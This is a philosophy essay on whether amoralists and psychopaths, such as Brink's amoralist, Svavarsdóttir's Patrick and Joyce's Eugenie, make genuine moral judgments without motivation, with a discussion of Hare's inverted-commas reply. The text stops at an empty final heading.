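# Psychopaths and Amoralists as Tests of Moral Concept Possession

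## Moral judgment, moral motivation and psychopathy

In moral philosophy, an amoralist is someone who appears to make sincere moral judgments but is not motivated by them at all. The philosopher Shaun Nichols described a possible example to undergraduates in a survey he published in 2002. In the example, John is a psychopathic criminal of normal intelligence who has hurt and killed people to take their money. He feels no emotion when he hurts them, and he says he knows it is wrong but just doesn't care.

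We can take John at his word and accept that he judges hurting people to be wrong but is not motivated by that judgment. Or we can say that he has learned which acts people call "wrong" and can sort acts accordingly, but does not himself judge any of them wrong. On the second reading, he is not an example of moral judgment without motivation. Philosophers have argued over such characters for decades, and some have turned to research on real psychopaths for help.

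Nichols asked 26 students whether John really understands that hurting others is morally wrong, and 85% answered yes. But when Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2014), in *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, gave the same text to 93 people online, only 48% answered yes. They also noted that John might still feel some faint reluctance, and that readers who want to hold a killer responsible may be quick to credit him with understanding. So they wrote a less violent and more tightly controlled case. Anna is buying a phone, and the shop has two identical ones at the same price. If she takes the left one, $20 goes to starving children in Sudan. She thinks that not taking it would be a typical case of what she classifies as "morally wrong", but she doesn't have the slightest impulse to take it.

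In a study by Björnsson and colleagues, 76% of people asked whether Anna *understands* that this is wrong said yes, compared with 46% of those asked whether she *believes* it. The philosophical dispute is mostly about belief, so the lower figure, which is close to an even split, matters more.

### What internalists and externalists disagree about

Moral judgment here means the mental state of taking an act to be morally right or wrong. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* (Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes this state from the speech act of saying so. People can judge silently, and a liar can say "that was wrong" without making the judgment. Motivation means any inclination to act, however weak. Someone who thinks eating meat is wrong, hesitates, and orders the steak anyway had some motivation to refrain, but other motives outweighed it.

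Internalism is the view that moral judgment is necessarily connected with motivation. Björklund and colleagues' simple version is roughly that, necessarily, if a person judges that she morally ought to do something, she has at least some motivation to do it. Externalism is the view that this link is contingent, so a person can make a genuine moral judgment with no motivation to act on it. An externalist can still agree that the link is very reliable, and can trace it to something deep in human nature, such as sympathy. Since most internalists have treated the link as part of what "moral judgment" means, a coherent description of an amoralist would be enough to refute them, even if no amoralist exists.

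Many internalists think simple internalism is too strong. A severely depressed woman, for example, may still judge that she ought to help her neighbor but feel no motivation to do so. They have therefore adopted conditional internalism, which restricts the claim to people who meet some condition, such as being practically rational or psychologically normal. In a survey of 102 metaethicists that Björnsson and colleagues report, 45 accepted or leaned towards internalism and 37 towards externalism.

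Philosophers also use "internalism" for other claims that are easy to confuse with this one. The view above concerns the psychology of people who make moral judgments. Moral rationalism is the claim that if morality requires someone to do something, that person has a reason to do it. A moral rationalist can hold that John has an excellent reason to leave his victims alone, whatever he judges. Internalism about reasons, associated above all with Bernard Williams, is the claim that a person has a reason to do something only if something he already cares about could move him to do it. If sparing people serves nothing that John cares about, then on Williams's view he has no reason to spare them, though he might still judge robbery to be wrong.

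Anyone who accepts both claims about duties and reasons has to say that John, who lacks the relevant desires, also lacks the reason and therefore the duty, which few people want to say about a murderer. That puzzle is about what John ought to do, whereas the puzzle about amoralists is about his state of mind. From here on, "internalism" means the claim about judgment.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

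John's state of mind matters to metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what moral judgments are and whether anything makes them true, because of a conflict among three claims:

- **Internalism:** moral judgments necessarily bring some motivation with them.
- **Cognitivism:** moral judgments are beliefs.
- **The Humean theory of motivation:** beliefs do not motivate by themselves; motivation also takes a desire.

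People expect a sincere moral convert to behave differently, which suggests that moral judgments motivate. Moral judgments also look like beliefs, since people argue about them, give evidence and call each other mistaken. But ordinary beliefs don't seem to motivate action by themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of a patient who believes that an antibiotic cures an infection. This belief moves her to take it only if she also thinks she is infected and wants to get better (or thinks she ought to).

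Suppose the judgment that stealing is wrong is a belief. On the Humean theory, that belief motivates only people who have a suitable desire, and it does not produce the desire by itself. So a person could judge that stealing is wrong, lack the desire and feel no motivation, which internalism rules out. At least one of the claims must be rejected or revised.

Non-cognitivists deny that moral judgments are beliefs. They think these judgments are closer to desires, which explains why they motivate. Peter Railton, Richard Boyd and David Brink, who think that there are moral facts and that people have beliefs about them, reject internalism instead. John McDowell rejects the Humean theory and accepts that seeing a situation rightly can motivate a person on its own. Russ Shafer-Landau rejects both internalism and the Humean theory. Michael Smith tries to keep refined versions of all three claims.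 He thinks that to judge an act right is to believe that one would want oneself to do it if one were fully rational, and he claims only that this judgment motivates people to the extent that they are rational.

One can also keep all three claims by reading "necessarily" differently. Björklund and colleagues explain this with an analogy from the philosopher Jon Tresan. Necessarily, a planet orbits a star. Nothing in the rock's makeup forces it to orbit, but a rock that drifted free would not count as a planet. Perhaps a belief likewise counts as a *moral* judgment only if motivation accompanies it, even though the belief itself motivates no more than any other belief does. On the simplest view of this kind, John could have exactly the same belief as an honest man and still not count as making a moral judgment. The three claims therefore conflict only if the motivation has to come from the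 judgment itself, which is how most people in the debate have understood internalism.

If John judges that hurting people is wrong but has no motivation to refrain, simple internalism is false, and non-cognitivists lose a key premise of their best-known argument. Brink based an influential objection to internalism on the possibility of such an amoralist. If John makes no moral judgment, the objection fails in his case, but this does not show that internalism is true, because he may fail to judge for reasons unrelated to motivation.

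### Using a word and possessing a concept

Anyone who denies that John makes moral judgments has to explain his fluent moral talk. So far as the story goes, he applies the word "wrong" to the same acts that other people do. But possessing a concept means being able to have thoughts that involve it, such as the thought that lying is wrong. A pupil who has memorized a page can write "photosynthesis" in the right gap on a worksheet without any thought about leaves making sugar. A small child may also think it wrong of her brother to take her toy before she has learned the word "wrong". People who use a word correctly nearly always have the thoughts that go with it, but John may be an exception. If he is a good enough mimic, listening to him for longer will not show whether he has the concept.

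### Psychopathy

A very similar suspicion underlies the modern clinical picture of psychopathy. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley set out that picture in *The Mask of Sanity*, first published in 1941, using detailed histories of fifteen patients. They were charming and intelligent, free of delusions and strikingly free of anxiety. They were also unreliable and untruthful, felt no remorse, seemed unable to love anyone and followed no plan in life. Many of them broke the law, but few were notably violent. Cleckley was most puzzled that they would steal or forge for very little gain at a high risk of discovery.

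Cleckley's explanation was that a whole side of life meant nothing to psychopaths. *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired* (Larsen, 2020) quotes a passage in which Cleckley compares the psychopath to a colorblind man. He says that goodness, evil, love and horror have no real meaning for the psychopath and no power to move him. The psychopath "can repeat the words and say glibly that he understands", but he has no way of noticing that he doesn't. This is a clinician's version of the view that John makes no moral judgment. Cleckley formed this impression from long acquaintance with patients and did not test it, and psychologists' later tests support it much less strongly than its fame would suggest.

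Researchers today mostly identify psychopaths using the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the psychologist Robert Hare developed. Each of its 20 items is scored 0, 1 or 2 for no evidence, some evidence or pervasive evidence of a trait, so totals run from 0 to 40. The research staff for *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* scored the items in the usual way, by interviewing each man and reading his institutional file.

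Eighteen of the items fall into two groups. *Psychopathic traits among a consecutive sample of Finnish pretrial fire-setting offenders* lists the eight that concern personality: superficial charm, a grandiose sense of self-worth, pathological lying, manipulation, lack of remorse or guilt, shallow affect, lack of empathy, and failure to accept responsibility. The other ten concern behavior and lifestyle, and include impulsivity, irresponsibility, being easily bored, living off other people, and having no realistic long-term goals.

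The usual cut-off score for psychopathy in North America is 30, while some Scandinavian researchers use 25. According to Wonderly, in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason*, the average person scores about 4, and psychopaths make up less than one percent of the population. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, describes psychopathy as a continuum with a conventional threshold, so someone who scores 31 need not differ in kind from someone who scores 28.

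Philosophers who use the results can't infer from a score above 30 that a man feels nothing about doing wrong. The four items that come closest to what makes John interesting (remorse, shallow affect, empathy and responsibility) together carry 8 of the scale's 40 points, so a man could in principle score zero on all of them and still reach 32. This is unlikely, since the traits tend to go together. None of the items measures whether the man judges anything to be wrong.

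### How psychopaths differ from the philosopher's amoralist

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the amoralist as an apparently rational, strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgments but remains utterly indifferent to them. Philosophers can stipulate that an amoralist has these traits, but actual psychopaths fit the description badly.

The most obvious problem with treating psychopaths as rational amoralists is that they may not be rational. Wonderly retells a case of Hare's in which a man on his way to a party wanted beer, found that he had forgotten his wallet and did not feel like walking back for it, so he picked up a heavy piece of wood and robbed the nearest gas station, badly injuring the attendant. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett draws on cases like this to argue that psychopaths are rational only in the short term, because they take up grand plans and drop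 them the same day, and use means out of all proportion to their ends. She and Steve Matthews conclude that psychopaths are poor candidates for the rational amoralist. Marko Jurjako and Luca Malatesti interpret the laboratory evidence as less damaging to psychopaths' rationality. They think that psychopaths sometimes miss information about how to get what they want, but can still pursue the means they are aware of. Even on that reading, the man at the gas station is very unlike the cool, self-possessed amoralist of the thought experiments.

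Psychopaths also may not be utterly unmotivated by their moral judgments, as the amoralist is supposed to be. Larsen argues that psychopaths have weakened emotions and that researchers have been wrong to treat them as having none. If that is right, a psychopath may have a little moral motivation that other motives usually outweigh, which is enough to satisfy simple internalism. Psychopaths' moral statements may also be insincere. The amoralist is sincere by stipulation, but pathological lying is on the checklist for psychopathy, so Sinnott-Armstrong worries that a psychopath who says murder is wrong may be giving a mere verbal performance.

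Psychopaths and amoralists also differ in conduct. An amoralist need not harm anybody. Anna only buys a phone, and a prudent amoralist might obey every law for fear of prison. Such a person could not reach 30 on the PCL-R, because full marks on every item outside the conduct group add up to only 20 points.

These differences limit what psychopaths can show. A psychopath who judged an act wrong and had no motivation at all to refrain would refute simple internalism, but he would refute Smith's conditional version only if he was also practically rational. Richard Joyce made this point against Nichols, who had aimed his survey at Smith. Joyce objected that the story of John does not show that John is rational in Smith's sense. Evidence about psychopaths might not refute externalism either. Even if no psychopath has ever made a moral judgment, a rational and indifferent person who does make them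 might still be possible, and most externalists need only that possibility.

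## The amoralist as an objection to internalism

David Brink gave the best-known version of this objection in a 1986 article, *Externalist Moral Realism*, and developed it in his 1989 book *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics*. The argument is short:

1. We can coherently conceive of someone who regards certain demands as moral demands and is completely unmoved by them.
2. If we can coherently conceive of such a person, then such a person is conceptually possible.
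3. If internalism is true, such a person is conceptually impossible.
4. So internalism is false.

Premise 1 requires a person who really makes moral judgments. *The Amoralist Challenge to Internalism* (2005) quotes Brink's stipulation that the amoralist regards the demands as moral demands "and not simply as conventional moral demands". Brink adds this because R. M. Hare had argued that such people use moral words only in inverted commas. The premise also requires that the person have no moral motivation at all. Brink distinguishes strong internalism, on which a moral judgment is enough to make a person act, from weak internalism, on which it supplies some motivation. Lenman (1999) points out in *The Externalist and the Amoralist* that the strong view is plainly false, since people often do what they think is wrong. An amoralist is needed only to refute the weak view, which is the one at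 issue here.

Premise 2 links what people can imagine without contradiction to what a concept allows. For example, people can imagine a talking donkey without contradiction, but not a married bachelor.

Premise 3 assumes that internalism is a claim about the concept of moral judgment, not about how human brains happen to work. Bartkowiak, in *The Role of Internalism in Moral Theory*, quotes Brink's view that the internalist's claim must be a priori and so can't depend on what morality turns out to require or on facts about people. She complains that this leaves out W. D. Falk and Bernard Williams. But on their behalf she defends the claim that nobody has a moral obligation without some motive to fulfil it, which concerns people's duties, not their judgments. Against conditional internalists, Brink needs an amoralist who also meets their condition.

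### Other ways of being unmoved

The reluctant meat-eater who orders the steak anyway is weak-willed, not an amoralist. Milevski (2016), in *Weakness of will and motivational internalism*, contrasts this weakness of will with a complete lack of motivation to do what one judges best, which is equivalent to amoralism. Many everyday examples look more like weakness of will than amoralism. Bromwich, in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, mentions a bully who accepts that he shouldn't taunt a classmate, and coworkers who start an affair despite believing it is wrong to cheat on their partners. Neither example suggests that these people feel no reluctance.

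The amoralist agrees that robbery is wrong and doesn't care. An immoralist, by contrast, rejects the content of ordinary morality. He may think that pity is a vice and that strong people ought to take what they want, and he may follow this code zealously. He doesn't care that other people call robbery wrong, but he doesn't think it is wrong himself, so internalists have no reason to expect him to avoid it.

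Depressed people are a more serious candidate. In 1979, Michael Stocker drew attention to people who lose motivation through severe depression, and Alfred Mele made a similar case about listlessness in 1996. Michael Cholbi replied in 2011 that real depression doesn't fit the description. Milevski, who follows Cholbi, agrees that depressed people understand moral words and mean what they say. Some research finds that they judge situations more accurately than other people. But Milevski sees no clinical evidence that they lose all moral motivation. A depressed woman may want to help her neighbor but stay in bed because she believes nothing she does will make any difference. This is only a possible explanation, and neither Cholbi nor Milevski shows that the motive is always there.

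Lenman offers internalists another way to handle cases of depression. He uses "desire" broadly enough to include wanting to want something. If the depressed woman wishes that she wanted to help, her case is consistent with weak internalism. If she doesn't even wish that, Lenman says, she is just an amoralist of a special and perhaps temporary kind, and internalists can treat her as they treat other amoralists.

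Partial indifference is also easy to mistake for amoralism. Someone who thinks swearing is wrong may swear freely but still teach his children not to, or, in Lenman's example, vote for the No Swearing Party. Internalists can accept this case because his judgment still motivates some of what he does. Suppose instead that a woman cares about keeping promises and sparing people pain, but has no inclination at all to pay her taxes, though she judges that she ought to. Simple internalism covers every moral judgment, so her judgment about taxes would be enough to refute it. But she would be a weak example in practice, because we know how she acts on her other moral judgments and would suspect that she doesn't really think tax evasion is wrong.

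### Patrick and Eugenie

In a 1999 paper, Sigrún Svavarsdóttir designed a character called Patrick to avoid most of these confusions. Bromwich quotes the case at length. Virginia has risked her social position to help a politically persecuted stranger, and she urges Patrick to help one too, which he could do at no apparent risk. He wearily tells her that he has no inclination to concern himself with strangers. When she says that helping is his moral obligation, he readily agrees but still can't be bothered, and later he shows no regret.

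Svavarsdóttir then adds facts about Patrick's character that count against rival explanations. He is honest to the point of cruelty and has nothing to gain by misleading Virginia, so he probably isn't lying. He has a reputation for courage, so he probably isn't hiding his fear. When pressed, he will discuss moral questions intelligently and take his own stand on controversial policies, so he seems to do more than repeat other people's opinions. He also says he long ago gave up any aspiration to live by moral standards. These details don't rule out a very faint motive to help, but nothing in the story suggests one.

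Making Patrick depressed would not make him a better counterexample, because the internalist thesis that Svavarsdóttir attacks, quoted in Skorupski (2001), makes an exception for people with more general motivational disorders. Wallace (2001) accepts that someone like Patrick is possible and describes two states of mind he might be in. Patrick may think that his duty gives him a good reason to help, but not care, perhaps because he is depressed. He is then irrational by his own standards, and his case is no objection to internalists who restrict their claim to rational people. Or he may think that he has a duty to help but that this gives him no reason to do anything. Wallace finds this second description more natural, and doesn't think that Patrick is making a simple conceptual mistake.

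Skorupski is less sure that Patrick can think this. Skorupski argues that if Patrick is failing in a duty, he deserves blame. But it is unreasonable to blame someone for doing what he had most reason to do, so if Patrick deserves blame, he had most reason to help. Patrick could accept this and still not be moved. If he insists that he had most reason to do nothing, however, Skorupski wonders whether he understands what blame is. Svavarsdóttir (2001) replies that both steps are open to question. Someone could believe, for example, that blaming people is never reasonable but that people have duties which we should encourage them to honor in other ways. Despite his doubts, Skorupski counts Patrick as a convincing counterexample to internalism as Svavarsdóttir defines it.

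Richard Joyce takes his example, Eugenie, from the Marquis de Sade. Eugenie is well brought up and has a keen moral sense until a pair of libertines corrupt her. Afterwards she still calls charity "good" and licentiousness "wicked", but she is now repelled by what she calls good and attracted to what she calls wicked. Strictly speaking, she isn't an amoralist, because her moral judgments strongly affect what she does. She is still a problem for internalists, because they expect her to have some motivation to do what she judges right, and she seems motivated only to avoid it.

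In one respect Eugenie is a better example than Patrick. Lenman complains that if someone believes an act is good and couldn't care less, it is a mystery how she differs from someone who doesn't have the belief. Eugenie's belief makes an obvious difference, because an act would lose its appeal if she decided it wasn't wicked after all. Joyce adds that Eugenie trusts her own judgment over everyone else's. She would want to do something she considered wicked even if the rest of the world thought it permissible, so it is hard to claim that she is only reporting what other people call wicked.

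But many philosophers find Eugenie implausible. People who do evil usually want something further, such as money, or give in to temptation, and Joyce designed her so that neither explanation fits. Bromwich doubts that a human being could plausibly be like this, and quotes W. D. Ross's remark that "Evil, be thou my good" is the maxim of a devil. Yet Brink's argument requires only that we can conceive of such a person, however rare or monstrous, and readers have understood Milton's Satan, who speaks that line, without much trouble for three centuries.

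### Who has to prove what

Svavarsdóttir doesn't claim that Patrick refutes internalism by himself. She expects internalists and externalists to disagree about him, and she builds her argument on that disagreement. Wallace's summary, which she recommends, comes to roughly this:

1. We can describe Patrick's behavior, and ask what explains it, without first deciding whether he makes a moral judgment.
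2. Externalists can explain it by saying that he judges that he ought to help and has no desire to be moral.
3. Internalists hold that this explanation could never be right, whatever else we learned about him.
4. When sensible people disagree about which explanations are in the running, those who want to exclude one must justify doing so.
5. So internalists must justify excluding the externalist explanation, and they can't do that by assuming internalism.

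Ferreira (2025), in *O debate sobre motivação no realismo moral naturalista não reducionista*, thinks this argument resolves the clash of intuitions in the externalists' favor. Svavarsdóttir claims less. She objects to using internalism as a test that every theory of moral judgment has to pass. She allows that internalism might follow from the best account of moral concepts, but then philosophers can't assume it when they choose that account.

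Johnson (2001) objects that scientists judge hypotheses by how well they explain patterns, so a single odd character shouldn't revive a hypothesis that does worse overall. Svavarsdóttir answers that investigators often explain single events, such as the collapse of a bridge. She criticizes internalists for dismissing one explanation before comparing it with the others.

Johnson also asks why Virginia bothers with moral appeals. She can see that Patrick has no desire to be moral, but Johnson expects her to go on describing the cruelty and injustice in more and more detail. He thinks this makes sense only if she believes moral considerations can motivate by themselves. Svavarsdóttir replies that many of us give up on people like Patrick, and that those who persist may hope the details will stir some feeling in him. Her reply seems right, since charities describe starving children for the same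 reason, and they can do so without any view about what the word "wrong" means.

Bromwich has a better objection. She gives Patrick a twin sister, Patricia, who hears the same appeal, agrees with it and helps. An internalist can accept that Patricia's judgment moved her, or that she also has a separate desire to be moral, but an externalist can't accept that her judgment *necessarily* moved her. By Svavarsdóttir's own rule, this puts the burden of proof on externalists, so which side has the burden depends on which twin we start with.

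The two cases differ somewhat, however. Skorupski rejects internalism but thinks that moral judgments often motivate people without any further desire. He can say that Patricia's judgment moved her by itself, and needs to deny only that it had to. So he can allow any account of what happened in Patricia's mind, whereas an internalist must rule out one account of what happened in Patrick's. Bromwich's case has more force against externalists who always explain moral motivation by a separate desire, as Svavarsdóttir does in her own theory.

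Wallace accepts Svavarsdóttir's conclusion and looks for a version of internalism compatible with it. He proposes that people are necessarily motivated to do what morality requires to the extent that they deliberate correctly and are otherwise rational. This depends on morality giving people reasons to act. Wallace believes it does, but he doesn't think this follows from the concept of morality. He therefore concedes that his version is useless as a test for theories of moral judgment.

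### Why amoralists seem puzzling

If amoralists are possible, externalists should be able to explain why so many people find them baffling. Svavarsdóttir suggests several reasons, which Björklund and colleagues list. People with deep moral commitments, or with an optimistic view of others, may find such indifference hard to imagine. Some may also want to close off the question "why be moral?". Most importantly, she suggests that people who bother to make moral judgments usually care about morality to some degree, so we come to expect this of anyone who makes them.

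If Svavarsdóttir is right, the puzzlement should fade once we learn why an indifferent person was making moral judgments at all. It does fade somewhat in Patrick's case, since he rarely makes moral claims and makes this one only because Virginia presses him. The rest may be what Svavarsdóttir calls "chilling amazement" at someone so emotionally impoverished. These suggestions explain how people could find internalism compelling even if it were false, but they don't show that it is false. Her argument about the burden of proof doesn't rely on them.

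### Whether conceivability is good evidence

Internalists often reply to Brink that premise 1 assumes what he has to show. Lenman says that the amoralist is conceivable if and only if externalism is true, so Brink can't just insist that we can conceive of her. Bromwich says that both sides can imagine someone who sorts acts into right and wrong as other people do but doesn't care. They disagree about whether that person understands what she is saying. Ferreira says that internalists who refuse to count anything as a moral judgment unless motivation comes with it are also assuming their conclusion.

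Lenman's complaint can't be enough by itself, because it would apply to every counterexample. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described people who had justified true beliefs but not knowledge. Such people are possible only if knowledge is something more than justified true belief, which was the point in dispute, yet philosophers took his cases as a refutation. They could do so because nearly all of them agreed about the cases. Metaethicists disagree among themselves about amoralists, and so do lay readers, although all of them know how to use moral words.

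Milevski concludes that externalists must produce a real person who is competent with moral concepts, judges sincerely and has no motivation to act accordingly. He admits that the last condition is extremely hard to establish. A person who does nothing may still have had a weak motive, people misreport their motives, and psychologists usually measure motivation by how fast, hard or persistently someone acts. This difficulty doesn't help internalists who credit every unmoved person with a motive too faint to detect, since they have no evidence for it either. Milevski also asks for more than Brink's argument requires, which is only that an amoralist be possible.

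People who can't imagine an amoralist have some reason to distrust their imaginations. Milevski gives the example of pain asymbolia. Philosophers used to treat it as a conceptual truth that pain is unpleasant. Then neurologists found patients with damage to the posterior insula, a part of the brain, who feel pain but are wholly indifferent to it. These patients typically smile or laugh while doctors test them.

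People who think they *can* imagine an amoralist may also be mistaken, just as a schoolchild may think she can imagine a largest prime number until she sees the proof that there isn't one. Johnson has a similar worry about Patrick. Svavarsdóttir reports that Patrick agrees with Virginia but never gives their conversation, and a summary can seem coherent when the full story would not.

Perhaps neither side is mistaken. Björklund and colleagues mention Ragnar Francén's proposal that metaethicists have different concepts of moral judgment. If Brink's concept allows unmoved judges and Lenman's doesn't, each may be correctly reporting what he can conceive. Patrick would then be a counterexample to internalism about Brink's concept but not about Lenman's.

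## Moral words used in inverted commas

R. M. Hare had an answer to Brink's argument more than thirty years before Brink published it. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), Hare pointed out that people sometimes use words like "good" and "ought" to report what others think, without making a judgment of their own. A writer can show this with quotation marks, as in "he went to all the 'right' schools", so Hare called it an inverted-commas use. If amoralists only ever use moral words this way, they make no moral judgments, and Brink's first premise loses its support.

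### What "ought" does, according to Hare

Hare thinks that moral judgments prescribe, which means that they tell people what to do. "You ought to repay him" tells you to repay him, and "I ought to repay him" is an instruction to myself. Hare's test is whether the speaker recognizes that, in agreeing that he ought to do something, he must also agree to the command "Let me do it". If not, he is using "ought" in some secondary sense. Hare also thinks that nobody can sincerely agree to a command addressed to himself and then not carry it out, provided that the time has come and he is physically and psychologically able to. Together these claims give an argument about amoralists:

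1. To judge that one ought to do something is to accept a prescription to do it.
2. Anyone who sincerely accepts a prescription to do something does it when the time comes, if he is able to.
3. The amoralist is able to do what he says he ought to do, and he doesn't do it.
4. So the amoralist doesn't judge that he ought to do it.

Premise 2 is hard to believe of weak-willed people. To defend it, Hare has to say that the reluctant meat-eater was psychologically unable to refuse the steak. But a weaker premise is enough, namely that accepting a prescription brings at least a slight inclination to follow it. The amoralist has no such inclination, and so hasn't accepted a prescription.

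Premise 1 is more important, and John Searle attacked it. People often use "Can you reach the salt?" as a request, but nobody concludes that "can" is an imperative. Perhaps "you ought to go" likewise just states a fact, even though people often say it to get someone to go. Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993), in *Logic, Fact and Representation*, replies that Searle assumes the sentence is basically a statement, which is exactly what Hare denies. This is fair, but externalists can equally say that Hare assumes the opposite. Hare shows how an internalist can describe amoralists, but only people who already accept premise 1 have to describe them that way.

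An inverted-commas speaker need not be a hypocrite. Rønnow-Rasmussen discusses Hare's example of a sadistic schoolmaster who really does order boys to keep silent, but hopes they will talk so that he can beat them. A hypocrite similarly uses "ought" in its full sense without meaning it. Someone who uses "ought" in inverted commas can be sincere, because he is only saying something about other people. So Patrick's brutal honesty is good evidence that he isn't a hypocrite, but it doesn't show that he is making a moral judgment.

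### Three ways to mean "I ought to repay him"

Suppose Tom has borrowed $50 from his colleague Lars and says "I ought to repay him". Hare distinguishes three things that he might mean.

Tom may be reporting what a group requires, meaning that he has to repay Lars to meet a standard that people around him accept. His claim is true if they accept such a standard, which a survey could settle. He can say it truthfully even if he thinks the standard is silly.

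He may instead be reporting his own feeling of obligation. His report is true if he has the feeling, such as unease whenever he passes Lars in the corridor, and false if he doesn't, whatever anyone else thinks. People can have such feelings without making the matching moral judgment. A woman whose parents taught her that shopping on Sundays is sinful may still feel guilty at the checkout, decades after deciding nothing is wrong with it. The feeling might even keep her at home, so being moved by such a feeling does not prove that someone has made a moral judgment.

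Or Tom may be making a value judgment, and so be telling himself to repay Lars. It is harder to say what would make this judgment true. Hare thinks no fact could by itself. In a late lecture, published in *Ethics*, he observes that "Shut the door" doesn't state a fact about the door. Tom can point to facts about the loan, but they support repayment only given a principle that debtors should pay, and Hare thinks Tom has to decide whether to adopt that principle. Brink, a moral realist, would say the judgment is true if Tom has a duty to repay Lars. On both views, Tom could be right even if his neighbors disagreed and he felt no unease.

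For most people the three meanings go together, so they rarely need to ask which one they mean. But according to Hare, someone who has held the same standards for many years may say "You ought to go and call on the So-and-sos" and mean only that certain people expect such visits. Hare calls such a standard "ossified". Rønnow-Rasmussen wonders how this change could be gradual, since a speaker is either telling someone to do something or stating a fact. He suggests that the speaker's desire may weaken until only a belief about the standard is left, but he doubts that having settled standards would by itself make anyone lose the desire.

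Judging and reporting also commit a speaker to different things. Tom can say "People here think I ought to repay him, but they're wrong" without contradicting himself. If everyone in his town changed their minds about debts, a report of local opinion would become false, but Tom could keep his own judgment.

### The anthropologist

John Searle, in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964), considers an anthropologist who studies the Anglo-Saxons and says that a man who has promised Smith five dollars ought to pay him. She means only that he ought to according to the Anglo-Saxons, and she may not care whether Smith gets his money. Hare's account fits her use of "ought". Her indifference wouldn't make her an amoralist, because she isn't giving her own view of what the man should do.

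If someone asked the anthropologist whether the man really ought to pay, she would explain that she was describing the local code. Patrick, by contrast, agrees that he has an obligation when Virginia puts the moral question to him directly. Searle discusses the anthropologist because critics might use her against his argument that promises create obligations. He answers that although one can read each step of his argument as a report of what people think, this doesn't show that the steps are only reports. Externalists can say the same about Patrick's remarks.

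### Amoralists with opinions of their own

Hare's account has more trouble with an amoralist who thinks his society's moral views are mistaken. Suppose Tom owes money to Lars, a foreigner, and nearly everyone in Tom's town believes that debts to foreigners don't count. Tom says, "They're all wrong about this, and I ought to repay him," but he has no inclination to repay Lars and feels no unease. If "I ought to" means "people here think I ought to", Tom has said both that people here think he ought to repay Lars and that they don't. But his remark isn't contradictory, and everyone in town would understand it. The same problem arises with Eugenie, who trusts her own judgment over the rest of the world's, and with Patrick, who takes an independent stand on a controversial policy.

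An amoralist can also form a view on a question that nobody has considered before. Suppose Tom, an amoralist, borrowed one coin of a new digital currency from Lars when it was worth ten cents, and it is now worth $1,000. Does he owe Lars the coin or ten cents? Tom thinks about the risk that Lars took and what they both expected, and concludes that he ought to return the coin, but he doesn't care. If people have no common opinion about such loans, his conclusion can't be a report of one. It doesn't seem to be a prediction of what they would say if they thought about it either, because he reached it by thinking about the loan and never considered what other people would say.

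These two cases are the strongest objections to Hare because they concern what the amoralist is saying. Tom knows that common opinion is against him or that there isn't any, so he can't be reporting it, and his "ought" has to mean something else. It isn't enough to object that amoralists seem sincere, intelligent and good with moral words, since the anthropologist is all of these too.

### Brink's reply and the charge that Hare's answer is ad hoc

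Brink complains that Hare doesn't take the amoralist seriously enough. He says it is "simply unclear" that amoralists must be using moral words in inverted commas, and stipulates that they regard the demands as moral ones. Silverstein (1994), in a review of *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics*, calls this bare assertion and says it will persuade only readers who already share Brink's intuition. Lenman adds that if the inverted-commas reading explains psychopaths just as well, they give us no reason to believe in Brink's kind of amoralist.

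These replies are reasonable if Brink has only his stipulation, but the cases of the foreign lender and the digital coin give him an argument. In both, Tom has worked out his own answer to a moral question, and the simplest explanation is that he regards the demand as a moral one.

Björklund and colleagues report that Svavarsdóttir and Adina Roskies object to the inverted-commas strategy as ad hoc. An explanation is ad hoc if the only reason to accept it is that it rescues a theory from a counterexample. Hare didn't invent the inverted-commas use for this purpose, since anthropologists and people with ossified standards do use moral words this way. But only Tom's lack of motivation suggests that he is using them this way. Unless internalists have other evidence that he is, the charge seems right in his case.

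Silverstein also thinks internalists can manage without inverted commas. Perhaps accepting that one ought to do something means intending to do it only in cases where other people's interests settle the matter, such as when every option is equally good for oneself. An egoist could then sincerely judge that he ought to repay a loan and still keep the money, because keeping it is better for him. He would be giving his own opinion, and his judgment would still be necessarily linked to a conditional intention. This helps less with Anna, who has no impulse to choose the charitable phone even though her own interests are not at stake.

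### Reporting a better standard than majority opinion

A defender of Hare can say that amoralists report what their society's moral code requires, which may differ from majority opinion. Lenman compares the amoralist to an atheist who thinks he interprets Scripture better than believers do, and who may well be right. An amoralist might similarly think she applies her society's moral code better than the people who accept it. Tom would then mean that the townspeople's own principles, properly applied, require him to repay a foreigner, and his remark would no longer be contradictory. This reply also covers the digital coin, because an amoralist can apply a code to new cases without accepting it. Similarly, a historian can work out how Roman law would treat a contract that no Roman ever signed, without having to obey Roman law.

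This works only if the amoralist shares most of the code's principles. Lenman accepts this limit and argues that it counts in his favor. If an amoralist disagreed with everyone about nearly everything, he says, we would wonder what she was talking about. We can understand someone who believes that the gods are a gang of malevolent tadpoles, but not someone who offers this as an interpretation of St. Paul. Lenman therefore expects a very eccentric amoralist to stop making sense sooner than an equally eccentric person who lives by her views. He may be right, but his evidence is his own intuition about what is intelligible, and externalists have different intuitions.

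The defender could allow for deeper disagreement by saying that amoralists report what ideal judges would require. She then has to say what makes the judges ideal. If they are ideal because they know right from wrong, Tom can't think about them without already having thoughts about right and wrong. Lenman makes a similar complaint about the externalist Ronald Milo, who says that amoralists judge "from the moral point of view". Lenman argues that explaining this as the good person's point of view only raises the question of who counts as good.

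If the ideal judges are instead calm, well informed and impartial, Tom's belief about them comes close to a moral judgment as Smith defines it, since that too is a belief about what an idealized person would want. The defender can reply that Tom accepts no prescription, so his belief still isn't a moral judgment, but then she is relying on Hare's premise 1 again.

Not everyone can use moral words in inverted commas, whichever standard amoralists use them to report. Lenman argues that if everyone meant by "good" only "what other people consider good", each person would be talking about what others think that others think, and so on forever. He compares this to a beauty competition in which entrants win by guessing which photographs the other entrants will choose. The competition is playable because people also have their own ideas about beauty. Silverstein thinks this dependence on ordinary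 moral judgments matters more to inverted-commas uses than any connection with convention.

### "Is it wrong?" and "Would people say it is wrong?"

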